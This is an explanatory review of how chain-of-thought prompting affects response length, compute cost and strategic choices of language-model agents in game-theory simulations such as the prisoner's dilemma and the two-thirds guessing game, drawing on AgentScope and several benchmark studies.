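# Chain-of-thought prompting in multi-agent simulations: effects on response length, compute cost and strategic choices

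## How language-model agents are simulated and what a step-by-step prompt changes

In a multi-agent simulation with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT act as the participants, or agents, in a market, a group or a negotiation. The researcher gives each agent a role, the rules and the history of the simulation, and asks for its next action. Chain-of-thought prompting adds an instruction to write out the reasoning before giving the action, often in a single line such as "think step by step". This instruction makes the agent's reply longer and the simulation more expensive to run, and it often changes what the agent chooses.

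Low cost is a large part of the appeal of language-model agents. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* that agents cost less to use in experiments than the same number of people, and that researchers can pilot an experiment on agents first. They also warn that agents do not always behave as people do. Many of these simulations use games from experimental economics, which have short rules, actions that are easy to count, and decades of results from human players for comparison.

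### Four games and one equilibrium

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking. Each cell below gives player A's points first and player B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A earns 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A scores more by defecting either way, and so does B, so two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, but all do better if all cooperate. The cooperation rate is the share of decisions in which agents choose the cooperative action.

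A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection passes the test, since a player who switches alone drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation fails it, because a player who switches alone rises from 3 to 5. The two mixed cells fail as well: the cooperator there can move from 0 to 1. So the game has exactly one equilibrium, and it is the worse of the two outcomes in which both players act alike. (This is for a game that the players meet once. When they meet repeatedly, today's defection can cost a player tomorrow's cooperation, and the argument changes.)

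The other three games need only a line or two each.

| Game | Rules | Play if everyone cares only about their own tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | Each of four players has 20 tokens and puts any number of them into a pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally. | Nobody contributes |
| Trust game | An investor has 10 tokens and sends any number to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee returns as much as they like. | The trustee would return nothing, so the investor sends nothing |
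| Ultimatum game | A proposer has 100 tokens and offers some to a responder. If the responder accepts, the split stands; if not, both get nothing. | The responder accepts any offer above zero, so the proposer offers the minimum |

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each token contributed returns 1.6 tokens to the four players combined, but only 0.4 to the contributor. If all four contribute their 20 tokens, each ends with 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 44 and the others with 24 each. In the trust game, an investor who sends all 10 tokens and gets back half of the tripled sum ends with 15, as does the trustee, but the investor has to send the tokens without knowing how many will come back. The ultimatum game is about dividing a sum and doesn't pose this kind of dilemma. Fan and colleagues have their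 agents play as responders, vary the offer from 10 to 100 tokens, and treat the game as a test of altruism.

### One round, from prompt to action

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model and the harness around it, which is ordinary code that builds prompts, processes the model's answers and tracks the state of the world. Each round of a simulation has four steps.

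1. The harness writes the prompt. It puts together the agent's role, the rules, the record of earlier rounds and the question. The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent has only as much of the past as the prompt repeats. The number of past rounds it can see is the history length.
2. The model generates a reply, one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and runs again on the text that is now one token longer.
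3. The harness extracts the action from the reply.
4. The harness updates the shared state. It works out the payoffs, records the choices, and carries whatever the agents may know into the next prompt.

A language model usually picks each token partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Temperature matters more in a simulation than in most uses of a language model. If the model always picked the most likely token, a thousand agents with the same prompt would all give the same answer. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Very Large-Scale Multi-Agent Simulation in AgentScope*, therefore set the temperature to 1.0 to get varied responses from agents built on the same model.

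An agent's choice is easy to extract from a one-word reply but harder to extract from a page of reasoning. An agent that reasons about the prisoner's dilemma at that length will write both "cooperate" and "defect" many times, and the harness may record the wrong one. Pan and colleagues deal with this by calling the model twice in every round, first to produce the reasoning and the answer, and then to extract the answer from that text. In their game, each player picks a number between 0 and 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The environment, a shared record that all agents can consult, stores the winning number after each round, and the next prompt includes it.

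### The same prompt with two endings

Pan and colleagues, who ran this game with up to a million agents, wrote its prompt in two versions. Both open with a line announcing a multiplayer game and then give the same two rules. The first version ends:

> Directly report your number without additional information.

The second ends:

> Think step by step and then report your number.

An ending of the first kind makes a direct prompt, an ending of the second kind a step-by-step prompt. Nothing in the second version gives the agent new facts about the game. It can still change the action, because of step 2 above: every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. Under a direct prompt *x*, the model goes straight to an action *a*, with probability P(*a* | *x*). Under a step-by-step prompt *x′* it first writes some reasoning *r*, and by the time it reaches the action, its input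 is the prompt plus that reasoning. The overall probability of an action is then a sum over all the reasoning the model might have written:

P(*a* | *x′*) = Σ<sub>*r*</sub> P(*r* | *x′*) · P(*a* | *x′*, *r*)

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent might work through the table column by column and write that defecting earns more whatever the other player does. After that sentence, "defect" is a very likely next word. If the same model, given the same prompt, instead begins by observing that two defectors get 1 point each and two cooperators get 3 each, "cooperate" becomes more likely. Written reasoning can therefore shift the choice in either direction, depending on the kind of reasoning a given model tends to write about a given game, and researchers have to find that out by experiment.

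*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique using arithmetic word problems. Each prompt contained eight solved problems followed by a new one. Ordinary prompts gave only the question and answer for each solved problem, but these also included the working, and the model then wrote out its own working for the new problem. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models. Small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts.

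The same researchers tested whether the position of the reasoning matters. When the models gave the answer first and the reasoning afterwards, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. Having them write a row of dots before the answer instead of reasoning did not help either. On these problems, then, the benefit came from the content of the text before the answer, not from the extra tokens alone. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from 2022 models and from questions with a right answer, which a prisoner's dilemma does not have. Simulation designers can easily make the mistake of asking for the action first and a justification second. The replies are then longer and cost more, but the justification comes too late to affect the choice.

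Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the worked examples were unnecessary. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised the accuracy of a predecessor of ChatGPT on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. They too used one call for the reasoning and a second for the answer. The added sentence hardly changed scores on single-step sums, and it lowered accuracy on a test of everyday knowledge from 68.8% to 64.6%.

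### Reasoning that the prompt does not control

Developers have since trained models to reason without a step-by-step prompt. With this built-in reasoning, the model reasons before it gives its visible answer, and a setting called reasoning effort makes the reasoning shorter or longer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the reasoning for one request can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. OpenAI hides the raw text, though developers can request a summary, and charges for the hidden tokens as output.

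Built-in reasoning follows the same basic mechanism as the formula above, with the hidden reasoning in place of *r*. But when a researcher switches to it from a step-by-step prompt, training shapes the style of the reasoning, the researcher usually cannot read all of it, and the wording of the prompt may no longer determine whether the model reasons. Results from step-by-step prompts therefore need to be tested again before they are applied to built-in reasoning.

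Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, has built-in reasoning that is always on. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept the previous version from reasoning, but does not stop this one at medium effort or above. At the default effort setting, high, a direct prompt therefore produces hidden reasoning followed by a bare action. An experiment that compares direct and step-by-step prompts on this model tests hidden reasoning alone against hidden reasoning plus visible reasoning. Comparing some reasoning with none, as earlier experiments did, requires a model that can still answer without reasoning.

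Several models allow reasoning to be turned off, mostly the cheaper and faster ones. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the options for the Claude models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels for that model, all with reasoning, whereas OpenAI includes a "none" level for GPT-6.1 Terra. Google calls its setting a "thinking level", and *Gemini thinking* lists three for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Model | Effort levels | Answer without prior reasoning? |
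|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No such setting |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Yes, through a separate setting, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No such setting |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Yes, with "none" |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | No such setting |

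An effort level only loosely controls how much a model reasons. Anthropic describes it as a signal to the model and "not a strict token budget", and the model determines for each request whether to reason and for how long. An agent in a simulation may therefore reason before one move and not before the next, even though the settings haven't changed. The default level also varies by model. If a request doesn't specify an effort level, Fable 5.2 runs at high and Opus 5.5 at medium. Two research teams could therefore use the same prompt with different models, leave the effort level unset, and run their simulations at different levels without reporting it.

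OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* called step-by-step prompts unnecessary for the o-series, an earlier generation of the company's reasoning models, and noted that they can sometimes hinder performance. That advice concerns how well a model solves problems and doesn't address whether such prompts still change an agent's choices in a game.

### Two purposes

The performance of simulated agents can be judged by two standards, depending on their purpose. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish agents that interact to perform tasks from agents that interact in simulations of human behaviour. A company that wants a bargaining agent needs good play, meaning the choices that earn the most. A social scientist who wants stand-ins for human subjects needs human play, including the mistakes. The measure for the second purpose is human-likeness, or how closely the distribution of agents' choices matches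 that of people in the same situation. Comparing averages is not enough, because a population in which everyone contributes half has the same mean as one in which half contribute everything and the rest contribute nothing.

The same edit to a prompt can serve one purpose and damage the other. Imagine responders in the ultimatum game who face an offer of 10 tokens out of 100. Under a direct prompt half of them refuse. Under a step-by-step prompt they all write that 10 is more than 0, and accept. As players they have improved, because each now earns 10 tokens where half of them earned nothing. As simulated people they have probably got worse, since human responders often turn down small offers and pay for the gesture. (The figures are invented, but the conflict is real.)

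Equilibrium choices are safe against opponents who also make them, but can lose against anyone else. In the two-thirds game, the equilibrium is for everyone to report 0, but Pan and colleagues note that a player who reports 0 will not always win, because the others may not be fully rational. They introduce the step-by-step prompt to make agents behave more like real people, but count the agents' movement towards 0 as a sign that it works.

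## Guessing two-thirds of the average: an experiment with up to a million agents

The two-thirds game run by Pan and colleagues is a good experiment to begin with because it measured how much the agents wrote, how long the simulation took, and what the agents chose. They published it in July 2024 to demonstrate AgentScope, a software platform for simulations with very many agents. The models they used are now old and had no built-in reasoning, so the results show how step-by-step prompts affected an earlier generation of models. The results are still worth studying closely, partly because the researchers also checked whether the agents were working the game out or remembering a famous puzzle.

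### Six models and four prompts

The six models came from three developers, who let anyone download them: Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B from Meta, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B from Alibaba, and Mistral 8x7B and 8x22B from the French company Mistral AI. (The numbers give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Each Mistral model combines eight smaller ones.)

The experiment used four prompts, including the direct prompt and the step-by-step prompt quoted in the previous section. The third kept the step-by-step instruction and added a note that all players are rational. The fourth included that note and another that all players will try to guess the others' strategies and adjust their own. Every prompt required two calls per agent, so a single round with a million agents took two million calls.

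### Counting levels of reasoning

Economists often interpret guesses in this game with the level-k model of reasoning. A level-0 player guesses naively, anywhere from 0 to 100, so level-0 guesses average 50. A player at any higher level chooses the best response to players one level below.

| Level | Expects the others to average | Guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no expectation | 50 on average |
| 1 | 50 | 33.3 |
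| 2 | 33.3 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 14.8 |
| 4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |

Kader and Lee (2024), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, write this as a formula. If the winning number is *p* times the average, a level-*k* player guesses

50 · *p*<sup>*k*</sup>

With *p* = 2/3, the guesses shrink towards the equilibrium of 0 without ever reaching it. The formula ignores the effect of a player's own guess on the average, which is negligible with a thousand players but matters with two. Solving the formula for the level shows that an average guess *g* corresponds to level ln(*g*/50) / ln(*p*). *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports that people's first guesses average about 37, or about three-quarters of a level. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) summarises the human experiments as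 showing that the most common answers lie between 22 (level 2) and 33 (level 1).

Pan and colleagues describe a different route to 0, starting from the top of the range. The average can't exceed 100, so the winning number can't exceed 66.7, and nobody should guess higher than that. But if nobody does, the winning number can't exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning lowers the limit toward 0. The argument assumes that all players are rational, know that the others are rational, know that the others know it, and so on for as many steps as the argument takes. It makes no assumption about naive players.

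### Longer replies and lower guesses

With Llama3-8B and a million agents on four machines, the simulation took 12 minutes under the direct prompt and 85 minutes under the step-by-step prompt. The average number of response tokens rose more than 150-fold. The increase can be this large because direct replies are so short. One Llama3-8B agent replied "43", which is a token or two, so a few hundred tokens of working are enough for a 150-fold increase. Running time rose only about sevenfold, partly because every call also involves work, such as reading the prompt, that doesn't grow with the reply. With the larger Llama3-70B, a million agents took about 10.6 hours under the step-by-step prompt.

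Model calls took up nearly all of that time. When Pan and colleagues replaced each call with a one-second pause and a random number, the platform ran a million agents in 40 seconds.

The guesses also changed substantially with the prompt. Under the direct prompt, agents built on most of the models guessed around 50. For Qwen2-72B, the winning number was 33.70, which implies an average guess of 33.70 × 3/2, or about 50.6, corresponding to level 0. Under the step-by-step prompt, the winning number fell to 12.76 and the implied average to 19.1, while the implied level rose to about 2.4.

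A population's average level may not match the level of any individual agent. Under the step-by-step prompt, one Llama3-70B agent took 50 as the likely average, multiplied it by two-thirds once and reported 33. A Qwen2-72B agent also started from 50 but multiplied three times, getting 33.33, 22.22 and 14.81, and reported 14. More than 30% of the Mistral 8x22B agents reported a number around 0.

The two Mistral models were also the exceptions under the direct prompt, with average guesses of 36.63 for 8x7B and 31.69 for 8x22B. Pan and colleagues attribute such differences to model size and architecture, but one of the replies they print suggests a simpler explanation for the larger model. Although the prompt asked for only the number, the agent first wrote a paragraph of step-by-step reasoning, in which it supposed that everyone would say about 50 and took two-thirds of that, before reporting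 34. (A reply from the smaller model gave the number first and a justification afterwards, so the explanation may not cover both.) Because a model may not follow a direct prompt, a researcher who wants a condition without reasoning has to check the length of the replies.

Pan and colleagues then let the game run for several rounds, with the last winning number in each new prompt. These are the average guesses of the Qwen2-72B agents:

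| Prompt | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35.30 | 25.16 |
| Step-by-step | 6.11 | 2.02 |
| Step-by-step, "all players are rational" | 1.55 | 0.14 |
| The same, plus "all players will try to guess the others' strategies" | 1.69 | 0.15 |

The step-by-step agents started lower and came down faster. Between rounds 3 and 5, the average fell by about 16% a round under the direct prompt and by a little over 40% a round under the step-by-step prompt. If every agent repeated the last winning number, the average would fall by a third each round. If every agent reported two-thirds of that number, it would fall by 56%. So the agents with the direct prompt came down more slowly than if they had copied the number they were shown, while the step-by-step agents' average fell at a rate between these two. In the printed replies, after a winning number of 12.77, one agent reported almost the same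 number, 12.7, and another reported two-thirds of it, 8.51.

The note that "All players are rational" lowered the guesses further, but unlike "Think step by step", it gives the agent information about its opponents. A good guess depends on the opponents as much as on the player's own ability. A player who could work through twenty levels but expects everyone else to stop at level 2 should stop at level 3. An agent that Pan and colleagues cast as a professor of game theory did this. It worked its way down, assumed that many players would get as far as 22.22, and reported 15. Its guess was far from 0 because of this assumption, and nothing in its reply suggests that it couldn't have continued.

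Both prompts with notes also contained the step-by-step instruction, and Pan and colleagues did not test the notes with a direct prompt. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the notes alone from their effect when combined with step-by-step reasoning.

### Why a lower guess need not win

In the first round under the step-by-step prompt, the target for the Qwen2-72B agents was 12.76. An agent that reported the equilibrium, 0, would have missed by 12.76 and lost to one that reported 25, which would have missed by 12.24. Under the direct prompt, where the target was 33.70, a report of 0 would have lost to every positive number up to 67. The best guess is about one level of reasoning above the other players, so an agent can lose by reasoning too far as well as too little.

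Pan and colleagues also ran a mixed game, with 500 agents each from Llama3-70B, Mistral 8x22B and Qwen2-72B. In the first round the Mistral agents consistently reported 0, the equilibrium guess, while the Llama agents stayed around 33 and the Qwen agents spread out, mostly between 0 and 50. The Qwen agents did best in that round, when 0 was too low to win against the other models' guesses. The Mistral agents came out ahead in rounds two, three and four, as guesses fell.

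A measure of good play has to count wins. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) scores each agent by its share of rounds won in a ten-round version where the winning number is 0.8 times the average. That score would not have helped in AgentScope's main runs, where every agent had the same model and prompt. Each round has a winner whatever the agents guess, so a prompt they all share cannot raise their average share of wins. The fall from 50.6 to 19.1 shows that the population moved towards equilibrium, but not whether any agent played better against the others.

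### Deeper reasoning or a remembered solution

The step-by-step prompt may have worked because it gave the agents room to name the game and repeat an explanation from their training data, rather than because they reasoned two levels deeper. The two-thirds game is a standard example in game theory, and explanations of it usually contain the exact sequence 50, 33.3, 22.2, 14.8. The models' training data probably included it many times.

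Some of the replies look like that. A Mistral 8x22B agent began by calling the game a classic problem and stating that the equilibrium strategy is 0. It then gave a derivation whose steps don't lead to that answer. The Qwen2-72B agent that reported 14 also named the game before it calculated anything.

Pan and colleagues tested for recall by changing the ratio from two-thirds to 1/2 and then to 51/100. The equilibrium is 0 for both new ratios, and reasoning through the levels gives almost the same guesses (25 and 25.5 at level 1, 12.5 and 13.0 at level 2). In a third version, they kept 51/100 and added a note telling the agents that their game was a variant of the famous two-thirds game. The last two columns are calculated from the winning numbers.

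| Ratio | Winning number | Implied average guess | Implied level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.21 | 12.4 | 2.0 |
| 51/100 | 11.85 | 23.2 | 1.1 |
| 51/100, with the note | 6.46 | 12.7 | 2.0 |

The agents played almost a whole level lower when the fraction looked odd, and a one-sentence note naming the famous game reversed nearly all of that drop. The note contains no arithmetic and no information about the other players, so it is hard to see how it could have helped agents that were already working the game out from its rules. Some of the drop may come from miscalculation. One agent worked out that 51/100 of an average of about 50 would be "around 51", and reported 51. But if miscalculation were the main cause, the note should not have helped so much.

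The next check produced contrary evidence. Pan and colleagues changed the rule so that the winning number was 5 plus half the average, which moves the equilibrium to 10 (5 + 10/2 = 10). Successive levels of reasoning now give 50, 30, 20, 15, 12.5 and so on, and an agent that only remembers the textbook answer will wrongly guess 0. Some Qwen2-72B and Mistral 8x22B agents arrived at 10 in the first round, and the guesses of agents built on these models moved closer to 10 over later rounds. They can't have copied that number from the standard solution. Another agent calculated 30, 20 and 15 correctly, but its memory of the textbook answer then overrode the calculation. It wrote that the equilibrium in games of this type is usually the lower boundary, and reported 0.

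These results suggest that the models had learned a method for solving the game as well as its answer. They could often apply the method to new numbers, but they were much more likely to use it when they recognised the game. This limits their use in simulations, since most situations worth simulating don't have a well-known solution.

Pan and colleagues also tested the roles that agents play, telling one agent to be a seven-year-old child. Under a step-by-step prompt, it started from 100, the top of the range, and took two-thirds twice to get 44.44. It then remarked that seven-year-olds wouldn't generally do the arithmetic exactly, and chose 40. A child might well choose 40, but is unlikely to reason this way. The role changed the agent's final answer but not how the model solved the game.

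Roles did have some effect in larger groups. Agents described as more educated generally guessed lower, and the widest gap between the average guesses at two education levels was 8.24 points for Qwen2-72B, 5.72 for Llama3-70B and 3.49 for Mistral 8x22B. These gaps are all much smaller than the 31-point change in Qwen2-72B's average guess caused by the step-by-step instruction.

### Other games and other agent designs

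Step-by-step prompts have a much weaker record in games that require more than repeated multiplication. In *GTBench*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested language models on ten strategic games, including noughts and crosses, Connect Four, Nim, a blind auction, a simplified poker, a negotiation and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared several ways of prompting the models, including step-by-step prompts and tree-of-thought prompting, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and chooses between them. They found that these two methods "do not always help". The models did badly at games where both players see everything and chance plays no part, but were competitive in games that involve chance.

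A plausible explanation for the contrast with the two-thirds game, though *GTBench* did not set out to test it, is that Connect Four requires harder reasoning. In the two-thirds game, each further step is one multiplication, and the whole argument fits in a paragraph. In Connect Four, the model has to keep track of a changing board in words, and one mistake about the position spoils all the analysis that follows. The standard of success also differs, because a Connect Four player has to beat an opponent, whereas Pan and colleagues' agents only had to approach an equilibrium.

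Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners*, used a two-player guessing game in which the equilibrium choice is also the winning one. The target is two-thirds of the average guess, so it always lies below the midpoint between the two guesses and closer to the lower one. If one player says 0 and the other 30, the average is 15 and the target is 10, which is 10 away from 0 and 20 away from 30. A player who says 0 can tie but never lose. People often overlook this. In the paper's human comparison data, only 11.9% of first-year students and 37.7% of professionals with relevant expertise chose 0.

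The agents ran on two Claude models, the small Haiku 3.5 and the larger Sonnet 3.7. Trencsenyi and colleagues varied three parts of the design:

- **The role.** An agent got no description of itself, a short one (novice or expert in game theory), or a full biography.
- **The number of calls.** A simple agent chose its number in one call. A two-stage agent first wrote down what it expected the opponent to guess, and chose its own number in a second call.
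- **The instruction.** Some agents had to answer three questions in their reply: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what should a person like me do in a situation like this? Trencsenyi and colleagues describe this as an additional layer of chain-of-thought prompting.

For simple Sonnet agents without a role, the three questions raised the number of zero guesses from 2 to 52 in every 100. This was the instruction's largest effect on zero guesses in the study, and it was much smaller when other parts of the design changed. The count rose from 5 to 10 with a short role description, from 9 to 11 with a biography, and from 4 to 8 in two-stage agents without a role. The two-stage design may have hindered agents by making them predict an opponent whose guess doesn't matter. Haiku agents almost never guessed 0, except under one design, where 14 in 100 did.

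Simple agents without a role already wrote out some reasoning before the three questions were added. Their responses averaged 189 tokens before and 311 afterwards, an increase of about two-thirds, compared with a 150-fold increase in AgentScope. So the rise from 2 to 52 came at least as much from the kind of reasoning the prompt asked for as from the length of that reasoning.

The three questions made Haiku's guesses more like those of human players, but if anything made Sonnet's slightly less so. Trencsenyi and colleagues measured how far, on average, the agents' guesses would have to move to match the human distribution. For simple Haiku agents without a role, the questions cut this distance from 22.1 to 16.7 points, although they did not teach Haiku the winning move. Sonnet played better with the questions, but its distance grew from 18.6 to 19.8 points. It chose 0 in 52% of cases, compared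 with about 23% for the human players.

In one configuration, many Haiku agents guessed 22 or 33, the textbook numbers for the game with many players, even though 0 beats both when there are only two. From a sample of the replies, Trencsenyi and colleagues suspected that these agents, too, were recalling game-theory material. When they moved the range of allowed guesses to 100–200, where the best choice is 100, Sonnet gave more invalid numbers than Haiku did, and the three questions lowered the share of valid guesses in every configuration. People are expected to find the shifted game no harder than the original. Trencsenyi and colleagues conclude that Sonnet, the larger model, is probably more prone to overfitting, which means relying on patterns from its training where they don't apply.

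### Guesses from newer models

Early chatbots played at level 0. ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2 both guessed 50 in a three-player version described in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025). Models with built-in reasoning guess much lower. Kader and Lee (revised October 2025) compared three such models with three standard ones. Each model played an eleven-player game 100 times, with no memory between games.

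Kader and Lee estimated depth of reasoning with the cognitive hierarchy model, a relative of level-k in which a player expects opponents to be spread across all lower levels instead of only the next one down. The figures below are the average number of reasoning steps under that model for three ratios.

| Player | Built-in reasoning | Ratio 2/3 | Ratio 1/2 | Ratio 4/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 2.39 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
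| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | yes | 4.42 | 2.52 | 0.95 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | yes | 4.00 | 2.83 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | yes | 2.46 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| People | – | 0.00 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. For example, the zero for people at a ratio of 2/3 has a confidence interval that reaches 1.09. The pattern across the columns is still clear. Within each company's pair, the model with built-in reasoning scores higher at both 2/3 and 1/2. Every model scores highest at 2/3, the ratio used in textbooks. Part of the drop at 1/2 is arithmetic, because repeated halving reaches the same number in fewer steps.

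That can't explain the collapse in scores at 4/3, where guesses should climb from 50 to 66.7, 88.9 and then the equilibrium of 100. This takes fewer steps than the descent to 0, yet only o1-preview scored above zero. Kader and Lee think it plausible that the models were trained overwhelmingly on versions of the game in which guesses go down. When they added feedback over ten rounds, every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to equilibrium at both 2/3 and 4/3. Most of the models could therefore get close to 100 after seeing a few results, but not from the rules alone.

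Kader and Lee compare different models, not the same model with reasoning on and off, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap. *LLM Strategic Reasoning* tested 22 models on a range of strategic games and also found that three models with built-in reasoning, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored highest on depth. Across the 25 models Affonso tested, strategic depth scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.90, a fairly narrow range compared with the differences in how much those models cooperated.

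None of this shows that deeper reasoning wins. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) placed models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, into recorded two-thirds games between people. Each model saw the results of the earlier rounds and had to come closest to the next winning number. In a separate task, the models made a first-round guess, and Huang and colleagues measured how far these guesses were from people's, using the same method as Trencsenyi and colleagues.

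| Model | Wins against people | Distance from people's first guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 35.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17% | 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16% | 19.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 18.6 |

GPT-4.1, which has no built-in reasoning, tied for the most wins of the 20 models in the benchmark and won about twice as often as GPT-5.4, which does have it. GPT-5.4 may have won less often because it played the equilibrium, 0, in first rounds, when people guess much higher numbers. A model that always guessed 0 would have a distance from people equal to the average human guess, about 37. GPT-5.4's distance was 35.5, so it probably guessed 0 or nearly 0 in almost every first round.

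Here too the models differ in more than their reasoning. Huang and colleagues asked for a number without requesting or forbidding reasoning, and they left every model at its default settings, which may have produced much more reasoning in some models than in others. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed closer to human first guesses than GPT-4.1 did, although both are much newer. So a more advanced model does not necessarily guess near 0, and a researcher can't predict from a model's general ability which level it will play at.

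## What determines the length of an agent's response

The model keeps writing until it generates a special marker that ends the reply. How soon it does so depends on the wording of the instruction, the difficulty of the decision, the model's training and, for built-in reasoning, the effort setting. The harness can also set an output cap, which limits the number of tokens per reply. The cap cuts off any reply that reaches it, possibly before the agent has stated its action, but doesn't make the reasoning more concise.

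In AgentScope, step-by-step replies were more than 150 times as long as direct ones. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) found a similar ratio in *SimpleToM*, a test in which models predict what people in two-sentence stories will do. In one story, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps in it at the supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model chooses whether she pays or reports the mould.

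| Model | Instruction | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model | Give only the answer label | about 2 |
| GPT-4o | Step-by-step | 230 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Step-by-step | 289 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Step-by-step | 298 |
| o1-preview (built-in reasoning) | No request to reason | 536 |

Without being asked to reason, o1-preview generated about twice as much output as the other models did when asked to. Its output also depended on the question. It averaged 486 tokens when asked whether a character like Mary knows about the problem, and 605 when asked whether her behaviour was reasonable.

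### The wording of the instruction

Two prompts that both ask for reasoning can produce very different amounts of it. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave agents the same 24 programming tasks with differently worded instructions. The models had built-in reasoning, so the results also show that a prompt can lengthen reasoning that the model would have done anyway. These are the figures for six open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download:

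| Added to the prompt | Reasoning tokens compared with the plain prompt | What the extra reasoning contained |
|---|---|---|
| Develop several approaches, compare them, implement the best | 2.4 to 7.4 times | About three approaches worked out and then discarded |
| Think deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | No more hypotheses, evidence or checks than before |
| Be certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times | Repeated checks of settled facts |
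| The task again, word for word | about the same | – |

The last row rules out prompt length as the cause. Agents reasoned longer when the instruction asked for more work. The extra work did not raise the success rate, which was 96.5% of runs with the plain prompt and 95.2% with the request for several approaches.

Weinberger and Hozez can call the discarded approaches waste because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In a simulated negotiation, any alternative an agent works out might become its offer, and no test can show whether the new offer is better than the old one. The multipliers are a reasonable warning that the same wording could lengthen responses in a social simulation, but they don't measure how it would affect an agent's choices.

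### The difficulty of the decision

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) come closer to a simulation in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked 16 models to name, for example, a letter of the alphabet or a city. Depending on the version, the model had to give any valid answer, the same answer as a second agent, or a different answer from that agent. The models' written reasoning was shortest when any valid answer would do and longest when they had to differ. People also took longest when they had to differ, averaging 4.9 minutes compared with 3.9 when any valid answer would do.

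The prompts for matching and differing told the models to "think thoroughly", but the picking prompt did not, so Ballestero and colleagues reran the picking version with that instruction. Reasoning grew slightly longer for most models but stayed far shorter than in the other two versions, so the task affected length much more than the wording did. The instruction changed the models' choices more than the length of their reasoning. Two runs of the same model agreed 57% of the time without the instruction and 45% of the time with it.

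In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) found a similar link between difficulty and reasoning length. They gave six kinds of task to gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI. The models wrote longer reasoning for the kinds of task that took people longer, with a correlation of about 0.89. Within arithmetic, they wrote more reasoning for sums with three numbers than for sums with two.

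Response length can differ between conditions in a simulation even if every agent has the same prompt. If a researcher makes the payoffs harder to compare, the agents will probably write longer replies. The researcher then can't attribute a change in behaviour to the payoffs alone without checking whether the reasoning also changed.

### Training and the effort setting

Developers can train a model to produce longer or shorter reasoning. *ExpThink* (2026) describes training that shortens reasoning on mathematics problems, most of all on easy ones. The average number of reasoning steps fell from 218 to 81, and words that signal hesitation, such as "but" and "wait", fell by 79%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 50.3% to 52.3%. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), similar training cut a coding agent's output from 105,000 tokens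 per task to 34,200, while its success rate dropped from 72.1% to 70.3%.

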